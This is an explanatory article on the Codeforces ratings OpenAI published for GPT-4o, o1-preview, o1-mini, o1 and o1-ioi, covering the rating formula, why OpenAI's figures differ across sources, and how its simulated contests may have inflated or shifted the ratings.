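# Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and o1

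## What a Codeforces rating is, and which models were rated

Codeforces is a website that runs timed programming contests and rates its human contestants. In September 2024, the AI company OpenAI rated four of its language models on the same scale. GPT-4o was rated 808, o1-preview 1258, o1-mini 1650 and o1 1673. All four ratings came from simulated contests, in which OpenAI gave the models past contests, and not from a live account on the site.

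*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning models, included three of the ratings. OpenAI (2024) published o1-mini's rating the same day in a separate announcement of that model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI published the ratings largely to show how much this training had helped. It called them "Elo" ratings, after the chess rating system on which Codeforces based its own.

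### Contest rules and scoring

Mikhail Mirzayanov founded Codeforces in 2009. The site holds a contest about once a week, usually lasting two hours or a little more. Contestants get a set of problems, ordered from easy to hard, and write a program to solve each one.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reproduces a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty. Given two strings of letters, s and t, the program must decide whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace instead of typing some of the letters. The task is easy to understand, but the strings can have up to 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds, so it can't try every combination of keys. The contestant has to find a faster method and code it correctly. A server then runs the submission on tests that the contestant cannot see.

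Points fall as time passes. Under Mirzayanov's original contest rules, five problems started at 500, 1000, 1500, 2000 and 2500 points, and lost between 2 and 10 points a minute, the hardest losing most. Each wrong submission cost another 50 points. A contestant who solved the 1000-point problem after ten minutes, on the third attempt, therefore got 1000 − 40 − 100 = 860. The Codeforces user djm03178, in a guide to the scoring system, gives the general rule for the main contests:

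score = max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

Here x is the problem's starting value, t the minute of the correct submission, d the length of the contest in minutes and w the number of wrong submissions before the correct one. Because of the first term, a correct solution always earns at least 30% of the starting value. Wrong submissions on a problem the contestant never solves don't reduce the score.

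Contestants also can't be sure during the contest that their solutions work. The server runs each submission only on the pretests, a smaller set of tests, and awards provisional points to a program that passes them. The full tests run after the contest, and a program that fails them earns nothing. Mirzayanov's early rules described two to ten pretests, which typically left out the largest inputs and awkward special cases. According to djm03178, pretests have since become stronger, and most programs that pass them now also pass the full tests. A contestant who has passed the pretests on a problem can give up the right to resubmit it and try to "hack" other people's solutions by supplying an input on which they fail. The contestant gains 100 points for a successful hack and loses 50 for an unsuccessful one.

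The easier contests rank contestants by the number of problems they solve and break ties by a time penalty, which adds ten minutes for each wrong submission on a problem that the contestant later solves.

### The rating formula

Points decide the order of finish, and after that they drop out. A Codeforces rating depends on the places people take and on the ratings of the people they finish ahead of or behind. In his first post on the rating system, Mirzayanov defined it through the chance that one contestant finishes above another. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, then

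P(A finishes ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

One contestant's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. If the ratings are equal, each has a 50% chance. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (Mirzayanov, 2015) puts the higher-rated contestant's chance at about 75% with a lead of 200 points and about 90% with 400.

In the September 2024 figures, o1 was rated 1673 and o1-preview 1258, a gap of 415 points. Dividing by 400 gives 1.0375, and 10^(−1.0375) is about 0.092, so under the formula o1 would have finished ahead with probability 1/1.092, or about 92%. GPT-4o was rated 808, which is 450 points below o1-preview, and the same calculation gives o1-preview a probability of 1/1.075, or about 93%, of finishing ahead. On this scale, the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview was about as large as the step from o1-preview to o1. o1 was rated only 23 points above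 o1-mini and would have finished ahead of it about 53% of the time.

A human contestant's rating changes after every contest. Codeforces first calculates the contestant's expected place, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other entrant finishes ahead. It then takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places. Someone with an expected place of 400 who finishes 100th gets a mean of 200. The site finds the rating at which 200th would have been the expected place and moves the contestant's rating halfway towards it. A small final correction keeps ratings from inflating over the years. OpenAI instead estimated each model's rating in one step, from the places the model would have taken.

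### Problem ratings, divisions and titles

Codeforces also rates its problems, on the same scale as its contestants. Mirzayanov explained when he introduced these ratings that a contestant whose rating equals a problem's has about a 50% chance of solving it during a contest. When the two ratings differ, the formula above gives the chance, with the problem's rating in place of the opponent's.

The Backspace problem has a rating of 1500. A person with o1's September 2024 rating would have about a 73% chance of solving a new problem of that difficulty. The chance would be about 20% at o1-preview's rating and about 2% at GPT-4o's.

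These percentages describe people, and problems that are harder for people are not always harder for a model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives problem-by-problem results for an early version of o3, the successor to o1. In one contest from December 2023, that model solved a problem rated 2300 in 6 of 1,162 tries, and a problem rated 2700 in 1,059 of 1,162. A rating averages over such differences, so it is a poor guide to how a model will do on any single problem.

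Contests come in divisions, from Div. 1, the hardest, to Div. 4. Mirzayanov's 2018 announcement set most of the current rating limits. When Div. 1 and Div. 2 contests run side by side, people rated 1900 or more enter Div. 1. A Div. 2 contest held on its own counts toward the rating of everyone rated below 2100. Div. 3 is for people below 1600, and Div. 4, added later, is for those below 1400. Some contests combine Div. 1 and Div. 2 and admit everyone. All four ratings from September 2024 were too low for a separate Div. 1 contest.

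Each range of ratings has a title. The thresholds up to Candidate Master come from a table that Codeforces published in 2015. In the 2018 announcement, Codeforces changed the lower limits for Master and Legendary Grandmaster.

| Rating | Title | Models in this range, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1200 | Newbie | GPT-4o (808) |
| 1200–1399 | Pupil | o1-preview (1258) |
| 1400–1599 | Specialist | |
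| 1600–1899 | Expert | o1-mini (1650), o1 (1673) |
| 1900–2099 | Candidate Master | |
| 2100–2299 | Master | |
| 2300–2399 | International Master | |
| 2400–2599 | Grandmaster | |
| 2600–2999 | International Grandmaster | |
| 3000 and above | Legendary Grandmaster | |

The title "Expert" is less exclusive than it sounds, since about 30% of the active users counted in the 2015 table held it or a higher title.

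### The four models

The baseline was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released in May 2024. In its 2025 paper, OpenAI calls GPT-4o a "non-reasoning LLM" because it lacked the reasoning training.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and described it as an early version of o1. The company said it was still working to make o1 as easy to use as its existing models. Full o1 followed in December 2024. The 1673 rating published in September was therefore for a model the public could not yet use, and OpenAI later published higher ratings for o1, 1841 and 1891. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning had taught o1 to notice and correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when the first was failing. These skills are useful in a contest where one overlooked case can make a program fail. The 2025 paper attributes the rise from o1-preview's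 1258 to o1's 1673 to further training.

OpenAI also released o1-mini on 12 September 2024. It was smaller than o1-preview and cost developers 80% less, but its rating was 392 points higher. OpenAI's description of the training suggests two reasons.

The first is specialisation. OpenAI optimised o1-mini for science, technology, engineering and mathematics during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Solving a contest problem takes little knowledge beyond the problem statement, algorithms and some mathematics, so a model loses little there by knowing less about history or famous people. OpenAI's other results from September 2024 fit this explanation. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1-mini scored 70.0% and o1-preview 44.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that also requires broad knowledge, o1-mini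 scored 60.0% and o1-preview 73.3%. o1-mini was not better at every computing task. It solved 28.7% of a set of high-school-level cybersecurity challenges, while o1-preview solved 43.0%.

The second reason is that OpenAI trained o1-mini with the same high-compute reinforcement learning process as o1, whereas o1-preview was an early version that had not had all of o1's training. This makes the finished o1 a closer comparison for o1-mini, and their ratings were almost the same. OpenAI did not publish how much reinforcement learning each model received, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of o1-mini's 392-point lead over o1-preview came from specialisation and how much from the extra training.

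### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had measured a program against Codeforces contestants before OpenAI did. The program, AlphaCode, was built specifically for programming contests. It generated many candidate programs for each problem, up to a million in some evaluations. It discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement and grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs. It then chose at most ten programs from these groups to submit.

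Li and colleagues ran AlphaCode on ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. It finished on average in the top 54.3%, and they estimated its rating at 1238.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on the company's Gemini models. Like the original, AlphaCode 2 generated a large number of candidate programs and filtered them, but it added a second model to score those that remained. On 77 problems from 12 contests, it solved 43% within ten submissions, compared with 25% for the original. Google DeepMind estimated that it did better than 85% of entrants, which placed it between the Expert and Candidate Master ranks.

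o1-preview's rating in September 2024 was thus barely higher than AlphaCode's in early 2022. However, o1-preview was a general-purpose model, while AlphaCode could only solve contest problems. The two were also rated on different contests.

Percentiles are even harder to compare, because they depend on who is counted. AlphaCode beat fewer than half of the entrants in an average contest, yet its rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger contestants compete more often, so they make up a larger share of a contest's entrants than of all users. In September 2024 OpenAI put o1-preview's slightly higher rating of 1258 at only the 62nd percentile. AlphaCode 2's 85% is a share of contest entrants, so it isn't directly comparable to the 89th percentile that OpenAI reported for o1 the same month as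 o1-preview's.

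## The figures OpenAI published, and why they differ

OpenAI rated full o1 at 1673 in September 2024 and showed a rating of 1891 three months later. A third figure, 1841, dates from January 2025, and its only source is one reader's report. OpenAI also gave GPT-4o two ratings, 808 and 900, on two pages it published on the same day in September 2024.

OpenAI published the 1673 rating in both of its September 2024 announcements and again in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* in February 2025. The 1891 rating appeared in a chart in OpenAI's video of 20 December 2024, which previewed o3. The commentator Alan D. Thompson (2024) recorded it as the 94th percentile. The 1841 rating comes from *o3-mini-system-card.pdf*, a draft blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, named after the file it describes. That file is OpenAI's system card, or safety test report, for o3-mini,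 a smaller reasoning model released on 31 January 2025.

| Model | Rating | Percentile | Date | Where OpenAI gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 12 September 2024; February 2025 | main launch announcement; 2025 paper |
| GPT-4o | 900 | none | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini announcement |
| GPT-4o | 900 | none | 31 January 2025 | o3-mini system card, according to Willison |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 12 September 2024; February 2025 | both announcements; 2025 paper |
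| o1-preview | 1250 | none | 31 January 2025 | o3-mini system card, according to Willison |
| o1-mini | 1650 | 86th | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini announcement |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 12 September 2024; February 2025 | both announcements; 2025 paper |
| o1 | 1891 | 94th, according to Thompson | 20 December 2024 | video preview of o3 |
| o1 | 1841 | none | 31 January 2025 | o3-mini system card, according to Willison |
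| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | 12 September 2024; February 2025 | main launch announcement; 2025 paper |

The percentiles from September 2024 don't rise in proportion to the ratings. o1 was 23 rating points and three percentile points above o1-mini, while o1-ioi was 134 rating points above o1 but only four percentile points higher. OpenAI called o1-mini's percentile approximate, so o1's three-point lead over it means little.

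### GPT-4o's 808 and 900

A chart in the September 2024 o1-mini announcement shows Codeforces ratings of 1650 for o1-mini and 1258 for o1-preview. By elimination, the third rating on the chart, 900, belongs to GPT-4o, the baseline. This matches Willison's figure for GPT-4o.

If GPT-4o is rated 900 instead of 808, o1-preview's chance of finishing ahead of it falls from about 93% to about 89%, so reasoning training seems to have helped slightly less.

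OpenAI did not explain the difference on either page, but its other results suggest a cause. In the main announcement, it reported that GPT-4o scored 50.6% on the science questions of GPQA and 88.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the o1-mini announcement, it reported 53.6% and 88.7%. The GPQA scores and Codeforces ratings for o1-preview and o1 were identical on both pages. Their MMLU scores, 92.3% and 90.8%, were swapped, probably because of a labelling mistake on one of the pages. If OpenAI had used different contests for the two pages, o1-preview's rating should have changed too. OpenAI more likely used different versions of GPT-4o, or different runs of the same version. It did have more than one version in use, and named "chatgpt-4o-latest" as the version in a separate comparison in the o1-mini announcement, in which people judged the models' answers.

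The 900 did not replace the 808. OpenAI went back to 808 in its February 2025 paper.

### The 1807 belongs to o1-ioi

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI gave a rating of 1807 for a model it had made by training o1 further on programming. Some readers took this to be o1's own rating. The wording makes it easy to mistake one for the other, because OpenAI introduced the further-trained model at the start of the section on coding and, a few paragraphs later, called it "this model" when giving the rating. In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that the model had far exceeded both GPT-4o and o1.

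OpenAI built the model, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, and never offered it to the public. It competed under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile.

Under a September 2024 Codeforces post by the user sberens, one commenter listed all four reasoning models with their ratings, attributing the 1807 rating to o1-ioi, and noted that only o1-mini and o1-preview were available. The commenter added that the names were confusing because people would expect a "preview" to be stronger than a "mini".

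### Where the 1891 and the 1841 come from

Codeforces users also noticed the 1891 rating when OpenAI showed it in December 2024. One asked why o1 now had that rating when OpenAI had announced 1673 in September. Another thought the figure was o1-ioi's, but the first user replied that o1-ioi had only 1807. OpenAI later published higher ratings for o1-ioi with extra methods for choosing submissions, but none was 1891. Others guessed that OpenAI had tested o1 pro mode, a version of o1 that used more computing power. Nobody from OpenAI settled the question in that discussion.

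The chart's bar for o3 had a darker and a lighter part, and users disagreed about whether the lighter part stood for more computing power or for problems that o3 had failed at the first attempt. On 21 December 2024 the Codeforces user raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, complained that very little was public about how OpenAI calculated any of these ratings. raoxj could find only a short description in the September announcement. OpenAI's February 2025 paper gives a fuller account, but its only rating for o1 is the old 1673.

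The 1841 rating for o1 is less certain. Willison reported four ratings from the o3-mini system card: 2036 for o3-mini, 1841 for o1, 1250 for o1-preview and 900 for GPT-4o. He evidently wrote the post, which he left as a draft, before OpenAI released o3-mini, because he expected the model "to be available shortly".

OpenAI (2025) dated the card 31 January 2025. The word "Codeforces" does not appear in the text of a copy stored in October 2025. The card lists five tests of coding and independent work: interview questions for research engineers, real software bugs, multi-step computer tasks, data-science competitions and code changes that OpenAI's own staff had made. A text search would miss a number inside a chart image, but none of these five tests would produce a Codeforces rating.

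The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the card after Willison read it. This has some support from Codeforces users who discussed o3-mini around its release. They also quoted 2036, which they gave as the model's rating at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks. They are unlikely to have got the number from Willison's unpublished draft, so he probably copied it correctly from something OpenAI had released. However, none of them quoted 1841 for o1. One user gave o1's claimed rating as 1800, but could equally have been remembering o1-ioi's 1807. The 1841 was probably a real OpenAI figure, but Willison's draft is the only known evidence for it.

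OpenAI's other statements from January 2025 don't fit his numbers well. The same Codeforces users gave o3-mini's rating at high effort as 2130, but OpenAI (2025) gave it as 2073 in the model's launch announcement. OpenAI also wrote there that o3-mini at medium effort "matches o1's performance" on Codeforces. At ratings of 2036 and 1841, o3-mini would have finished ahead of o1 about 75% of the time, too often for their performance to match. It looks as though OpenAI had two sets of o3-mini results around the release, and the 1841 may belong to the set it dropped.

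OpenAI did not state o1's rating in the text of its o3-mini announcement or of its April 2025 announcement of the finished o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025).

### What could have raised o1's rating

OpenAI's rating for o1 rose 218 points, from 1673 in September 2024 to 1891 in December. Under the rating formula, the December o1 would have beaten the September one about 78% of the time. OpenAI's ratings for o3 varied much less, from 2727 in December 2024 to 2724 in the February 2025 paper and 2706 in April 2025. The 218-point gap needs an explanation, but ordinary variation between test runs might account for the 50 points between 1841 and 1891.

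OpenAI may have tested a later checkpoint, a version of o1 saved after more training. The dates are consistent with this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a page of results from a reasoning test, dates the release of full o1 to 5 December 2024. That was twelve weeks after OpenAI published the 1673 rating in September and fifteen days before it showed the 1891 rating. More training had also raised ratings before, from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o1-ioi.

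The o3-mini system card offers further support. In it, OpenAI warned that its comparison figures for models already in use "are from the latest versions of those models" and might differ slightly from the figures at launch. This would explain why o1's rating in an early copy of the card differed from the September figure. But OpenAI's examples were GPT-4o and o1-mini, not o1, and the difference between 1673 and 1841 is 168 points, which is more than slight.

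The February 2025 paper, published two months after o1's full release, still gives o1 a rating of 1673. But its ratings and percentiles for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 are identical to those from September 2024, so OpenAI probably reused the old results without testing the released model again. The paper is therefore weak evidence against a later checkpoint.

Some Codeforces users instead attributed the difference to OpenAI letting o1 think for longer. OpenAI did report in January 2025 that o3-mini's Codeforces rating rose with each step up in reasoning effort. But in September 2024 it had said that, unless it stated otherwise, it tested o1 at "the maximal test-time compute setting" (test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering). It did not state otherwise for Codeforces, so the 1673 rating should already have been o1's best result at the settings of the time.

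That explanation is still possible, because OpenAI could have added a higher setting by December or combined many attempts at each problem. In the September 2024 announcement, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked the answer from 1,000 attempts. A similar method could plausibly have added 200 points on Codeforces, but there is no evidence that OpenAI used one for the 1891 rating.

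OpenAI could also have changed the contests, since it had at least two sets. According to the February 2025 paper, it first used a set made up mainly of Div. 2 problems. When the models began to do very well on those, it built a harder set from Div. 1 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024. Because the models' performance varied so much from problem to problem, the two sets could easily give the same model different ratings.

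It is unclear which set of contests produced which rating. The paper presents the 1673 as a result on Div. 1 contests, but its appendix, which is mainly about o3, suggests that the Div. 1 set came later. A rating of 1673 would be an odd reason to build a harder test. If the 1673 did come from the easier set, the change of contests might partly explain the rise to 1891. OpenAI did not describe the contests behind the 1891 when it showed that figure.

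A later checkpoint is the best supported of these explanations, but the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI may have changed more than one thing.

### How soon other models overtook o1

OpenAI's December 2024 chart listed o1 at 1891 and o3 at 2727. It came out 99 days after OpenAI announced o1 and 15 days after it released the full model. A rating of 2727 is in the International Grandmaster range on Codeforces, and Thompson lists it at the 99.8th percentile. The 836-point gap implies that o3 would have finished ahead of o1 more than 99% of the time.

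OpenAI's February 2025 paper shows a similar jump on the olympiad problems. o3 scored 395.64 points on the six problems from the 2024 IOI, again with 50 submissions for each. The threshold for a gold medal was about 360, and o1-ioi had scored 213 in the contest itself. The best human contestants were still ahead of o3 on Codeforces. They solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests OpenAI had used, and OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active contestants.

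OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. The Pulse by 42neurons, a newsletter written that day, gives o3 a Codeforces rating of 2706 and o4-mini a rating of 2719. OpenAI removed o1 from the ChatGPT menu for most paying users the same day, a little over four months after its full release.

Small models soon passed o1 as well. In 2025 OpenAI published ratings for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could download and run. The larger model reached 2622 with software tools, and the smaller one reached 2230 without them, which was 339 points above the highest rating OpenAI had shown for o1.

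## How OpenAI simulated the contests

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it described its Codeforces method in one sentence, writing that its evaluations "closely matched competition rules and allowed for 10 submissions". It did not name the contests or explain how it timed the models or turned their results into ratings.

That month, a Codeforces user called yummy, a member of OpenAI's reasoning team, posted programs that o1-ioi had written for the olympiad problems. A commenter asked whether the model had entered rated contests under a username. According to a reply, evidently from the team, OpenAI had simulated the contests, with at most ten submissions per problem. It calculated a score from the submissions, used the score to find a place, and estimated a rating from that place.

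*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, from February 2025, gives the fullest account of the simulation. Appendix B describes step by step how OpenAI simulated contests to rate o3. OpenAI may not have followed all the same steps when it rated o1 five months earlier.

### Contests and judging

OpenAI tested o3 on twelve contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. It called them Div. 1 contests, but eight were also open to lower-rated contestants and began with problems rated 800 or 900. The other four were only for Div. 1 contestants, and their easiest problems were rated between 1300 and 1700.

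OpenAI included every Div. 1 problem it had access to from after o3's training data ended, except those from one contest. It left that contest out because it contained an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge while it runs, and such problems are awkward to grade.

Each program had to pass the full tests within time and memory limits. To check that its own grading matched the site's, OpenAI submitted some solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces by hand.

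OpenAI took the limit of ten submissions per problem from AlphaCode. It counted a problem as solved if any of the ten passed the full tests. The submissions were independent, so the model could not use a failed program to improve the next one, as a person would. Failed submissions lowered the score for a problem that the model later solved. The total score determined the model's rank among the human contestants.

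### From places to a rating

OpenAI looked for the rating that made the model's rankings most likely, given the ratings of the people in each contest. It used Codeforces' formula for the chance that one contestant finishes ahead of another. The version printed in Appendix B presumably contains a misprint, because it lacks the "1 +" in the denominator and would give each of two equally rated contestants a 100% chance of finishing ahead of the other.

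A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that a player rated 1673 competes against three people rated 1200, 1500 and 1800. Their chances of finishing ahead of the player are:

- rated 1200: 1 / (1 + 10^(473/400)) ≈ 0.06
- rated 1500: 1 / (1 + 10^(173/400)) ≈ 0.27
- rated 1800: 1 / (1 + 10^(−127/400)) ≈ 0.68

These add up to 1.01, so the player should expect about one person to finish ahead, which means second place.

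To rate a model, OpenAI had to work in the other direction, from the place to the rating. Let P_i(R) be the chance that person i finishes ahead of a model rated R. If each comparison with a person counts as a separate result, the likelihood of the model's place is the product of P_i(R) for everyone who finished ahead and 1 − P_i(R) for everyone who finished behind. It is greatest at the rating where

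Σ P_i(R) = the number of people who finished ahead

In the example, a model that came second would therefore get a rating of about 1675, and one that came third would get about 1325. One place changes the rating by 350 points because there are only three opponents. A model that came first would have no finite rating, because a higher one would always fit better. Real contests have far more entrants, so a single place matters very little, but solving one more problem can still move a model past hundreds of people.

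OpenAI fitted one rating to all twelve contests and used averages so that the largest contests did not dominate. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark from outside OpenAI, uses a separate calculation for each contest. OpenAI tested its method on people and found that it recovered their known ratings. A simpler estimate, based on the average share of problems a person solved, gave similar values. The conversion from places to ratings is therefore the least doubtful part of the procedure, and most of the doubts are about how the models got their places.

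### Which contests gave o1 its 1673

The main gap in OpenAI's account is the lack of problem-by-problem results for o1. In the paper's section on o1, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B for the problems its models could solve, but the appendix gives these results only for o3.

It is also uncertain whether o1's 1673 rating came from the twelve Div. 1 contests or from the earlier, mostly Div. 2 problems, which OpenAI used as a validation set to check progress during training. The dates give some reason to suspect the earlier set. The last of the twelve contests took place on 30 August 2024, only 13 days before OpenAI published the rating. OpenAI could have tested o1 on some or all of them in that time, but the schedule would have been tight.

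The choice of contests matters because separate Div. 1 contests are a poor way to measure a contestant at o1's level. In the contest of 30 August, the three easiest problems had ratings of 1700, 1800 and 2300. A person rated 1673 would have about a 46% chance of solving the easiest and a 32% chance of solving the next, so their place would depend almost entirely on those two problems. A Div. 2 contest has more problems near that level. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of contests could change a model's rating by up to 1,122 points, and the order of its submissions by up to 394.

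### Pretests and repeated tries

A person whose program passes the pretests but fails the full tests finds out only after the contest, too late to fix it, and gets no points for the problem. In OpenAI's simulation, the same program would use up only one of the model's ten submissions, and the model could still solve the problem with another.

OpenAI acknowledges this difference in its February 2025 paper. It didn't know which tests had been pretests, so it could not reproduce the human conditions exactly. But it said that Div. 1 pretests are typically strong, meaning their results closely match those of the full tests, and that o3 usually had few failures before a success.

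The results support this reply for o3. It solved 73 of the 102 problems, 62 of them with its first submission. On the other 11 it had 24 failed submissions, eight of them on a single problem. Even if every failed program had passed the pretests, the objection would apply to only those 11 problems, and the real number is probably much smaller.

The reply is less convincing for o1. OpenAI did not publish how many of o1's submissions failed, and o1 probably failed more often because it is a weaker model. If the 1673 rating came from the earlier validation set, OpenAI's point about Div. 1 pretests would not apply to most of the problems.

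Extra tries can raise a model's rating substantially. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems collected during contests. It rated o4-mini at medium reasoning effort at 1793 with one try per problem and 2334 with ten. The difference overstates the benefit in a contest, because the paper's rating method doesn't penalize wrong submissions. Allowing ten tries isn't unfair in itself, since people can also resubmit, but a rating based on ten tries is a poor guide to how often a model's first answer will work.

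### Speed

A model can work on every problem at once, while a person has to take them one after another. This is a large advantage under Codeforces' scoring rules. In a two-hour contest, a problem that starts at 2500 points is worth 2490 after one minute and 1500 after 100 minutes. The 990-point difference is about what a contestant would get for solving another, easier problem.

In December 2024, before OpenAI had explained how it handled time, raoxj calculated how much a solver could gain by being fast. For each of eight recent contests, raoxj found the score of the person whose performance was closest to 2727, the rating OpenAI had just announced for o3. raoxj then counted how many problems a model would need to solve to reach that score, assuming it solved them in order of difficulty, each within the first minute and with its first submission.

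In Codeforces Round 980 (Div. 1), the model would have needed 2532 points, which it could have got by solving the first two problems and having a 68.6% chance of solving the third. The second and third problems were rated 1700 and 2400. In all three separate Div. 1 contests, it was enough to be sure of solving problems rated up to 1600 or 1700 and to have a 69% to 83% chance of solving one rated between 2100 and 2400. The combined contests were slightly more demanding, and the hardest problem the model needed to solve was rated as high as 2500. When raoxj allowed for one wrong submission per problem, the model needed a better chance of solving the problems but didn't need to solve harder ones.

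raoxj concluded that the reasoning skill behind a rating of 2727 could be closer to that of a person rated 2200 to 2300. The same argument applied to the rating of about 1900 that OpenAI had shown for o1. If it came from Div. 2 contests, a fast model might have needed only to solve problems rated about 1400 reliably and have a good chance at those rated 1700 to 1800.

OpenAI resolved most of this for o3 in a paper two months later. For each problem that o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved it with the same number of failed submissions, so o3 got no credit for answering in the first minute. OpenAI wrote that o3 would have rated higher if it had been scored on its real thinking time, with enough computing power to run everything in parallel. o3 also did not depend on easy problems. It solved 11 of the 35 problems rated 2700 or higher, while raoxj's fast solver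 would not have needed to solve any that hard in any contest where the problem ratings were available.

The median rule introduces some bias. Mostly very strong contestants solve the hardest problems, so o3 got credit for their speed on those problems. On the easy problems it got the speed of an average entrant, which is slow for someone rated above 2700. raoxj had instead suggested giving the model only a few minutes for the whole contest, then stretching its solving times to the normal length when calculating the score.

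It is unclear whether OpenAI used the median rule for o1 in September 2024. Zheng and colleagues estimated in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that assuming instant typing adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating, but did not show how they got this figure. If OpenAI assumed instant answers and the estimate is right, o1's rating of 1673 would fall to between 1373 and 1473, making it a Pupil or a Specialist on Codeforces rather than an Expert. The gaps between OpenAI's models would probably change less, since all the models would have had the same kind of advantage.

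Zheng and colleagues avoided this difficulty by ignoring time. They treated each problem as an opponent with a known rating and looked for the rating that best fitted the model's successes and failures. With one try per problem, they rated a November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 592, which is 216 points below OpenAI's figure of 808. The gap can't be attributed to speed alone, because the number of tries, the problems and the version of GPT-4o also differed. They did not include o1.

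### Leaked problems

Codeforces problems and their solutions stay online after a contest. A model trained on them could reproduce a memorized solution instead of solving the problem, which would make its rating too high.

OpenAI's main safeguard was to use contests held after its training data ended. Its developer documentation pages, *o1*, *o1 Preview* and *o1-mini*, list a knowledge cut-off of 1 October 2023 for all three models, almost twelve weeks before the earliest of the twelve contests. According to the February 2025 paper, the contests also came after the cut-off for the data used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training for which programming problems are an obvious choice.

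As a further check, OpenAI searched the training data for the test problems using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so this search could find reworded problems that a search for exact phrases would miss. OpenAI reported that the models had not seen the test problems, but did not publish how similar two texts had to be to count as a match.

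Together these protect well against leaks, at least for the Div. 1 contests. OpenAI gave no dates for the mostly Div. 2 validation set, so the protection is harder to judge if the 1673 rating came from there.

### Choosing which programs to submit

A model can write thousands of programs for a problem but submit only ten, so its rating also depends on how well those ten are chosen. OpenAI measured this effect with o1-ioi. The public tests are the examples that contestants can see before they submit.

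| How OpenAI chose o1-ioi's submissions | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| without the filter or the full selection method | 1807 | 93rd |
| after dropping programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| with the full selection method | 2214 | 98th |

Dropping programs that failed the public tests raised the rating by 285 points, compared with 134 from the extra training that turned o1 into o1-ioi. The filter was very simple, and most people do the same when they try their program on the examples before submitting it. In this respect, the 1807 rating probably understates what o1-ioi could do under normal contest conditions.

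The full selection method added another 122 points to o1-ioi's rating. OpenAI designed it for the 2024 olympiad, where many problems consist of subtasks that earn points separately. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, as well as programs to generate random test inputs and check that they were valid. OpenAI grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on 256 of these inputs. It then ranked the groups using the programs' errors on the generated and public tests and a scoring function learned from data. In the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with this method, 57 more than it would have averaged with 50 submissions picked at random.

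o3 also benefited from selection. It wrote 1,162 programs for each Codeforces problem, and a learned scoring function chose the ten to submit. OpenAI also gave the chance that ten programs picked without this ranking would include a correct one. Added up over all 102 problems, these chances come to about 62 solved problems, compared with the 73 that o3 solved with the ranking. On one problem rated 1700, only 9 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included one of them about 8% of the time, but with the ranking o3 solved the problem on its fourth submission.

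OpenAI did not explain how it chose o1's submissions in September 2024. It attributed the rise from o1's 1673 to o1-ioi's 1807 to further training, which suggests that neither rating involved special selection. If so, a filter based on the public tests would probably have raised o1's rating too, perhaps by more than the 218 points between its 1673 and the 1891 that OpenAI showed in December.

The gain would have been smaller if o1 was already running its programs on the examples while it thought. The February 2025 paper says o1 was trained to write and run code, but not whether it could do so in the Codeforces tests. Running code may have made a large difference for later models. OpenAI rated o4-mini at 2719 with tools for running code. Zheng and colleagues allowed it ten tries but no tools. Their rating was still almost 400 points lower, and they suspected the lack of tools was the main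 reason.

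## What outside tests found

In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team rated o1-mini at 1578, which is 72 points below the 1650 that OpenAI had published four months earlier. Under the rating formula, someone rated 1650 would finish ahead of someone rated 1578 only about 60% of the time.

The Qwen team's benchmark, CodeElo, is the most direct outside check on OpenAI's figures because it submitted each program to Codeforces and used the site's verdicts. Other coding benchmarks usually lack the site's hidden tests and can't grade problems that accept many answers. They may also run programs on faster or slower machines, which can affect whether a program finishes within a two-second limit.

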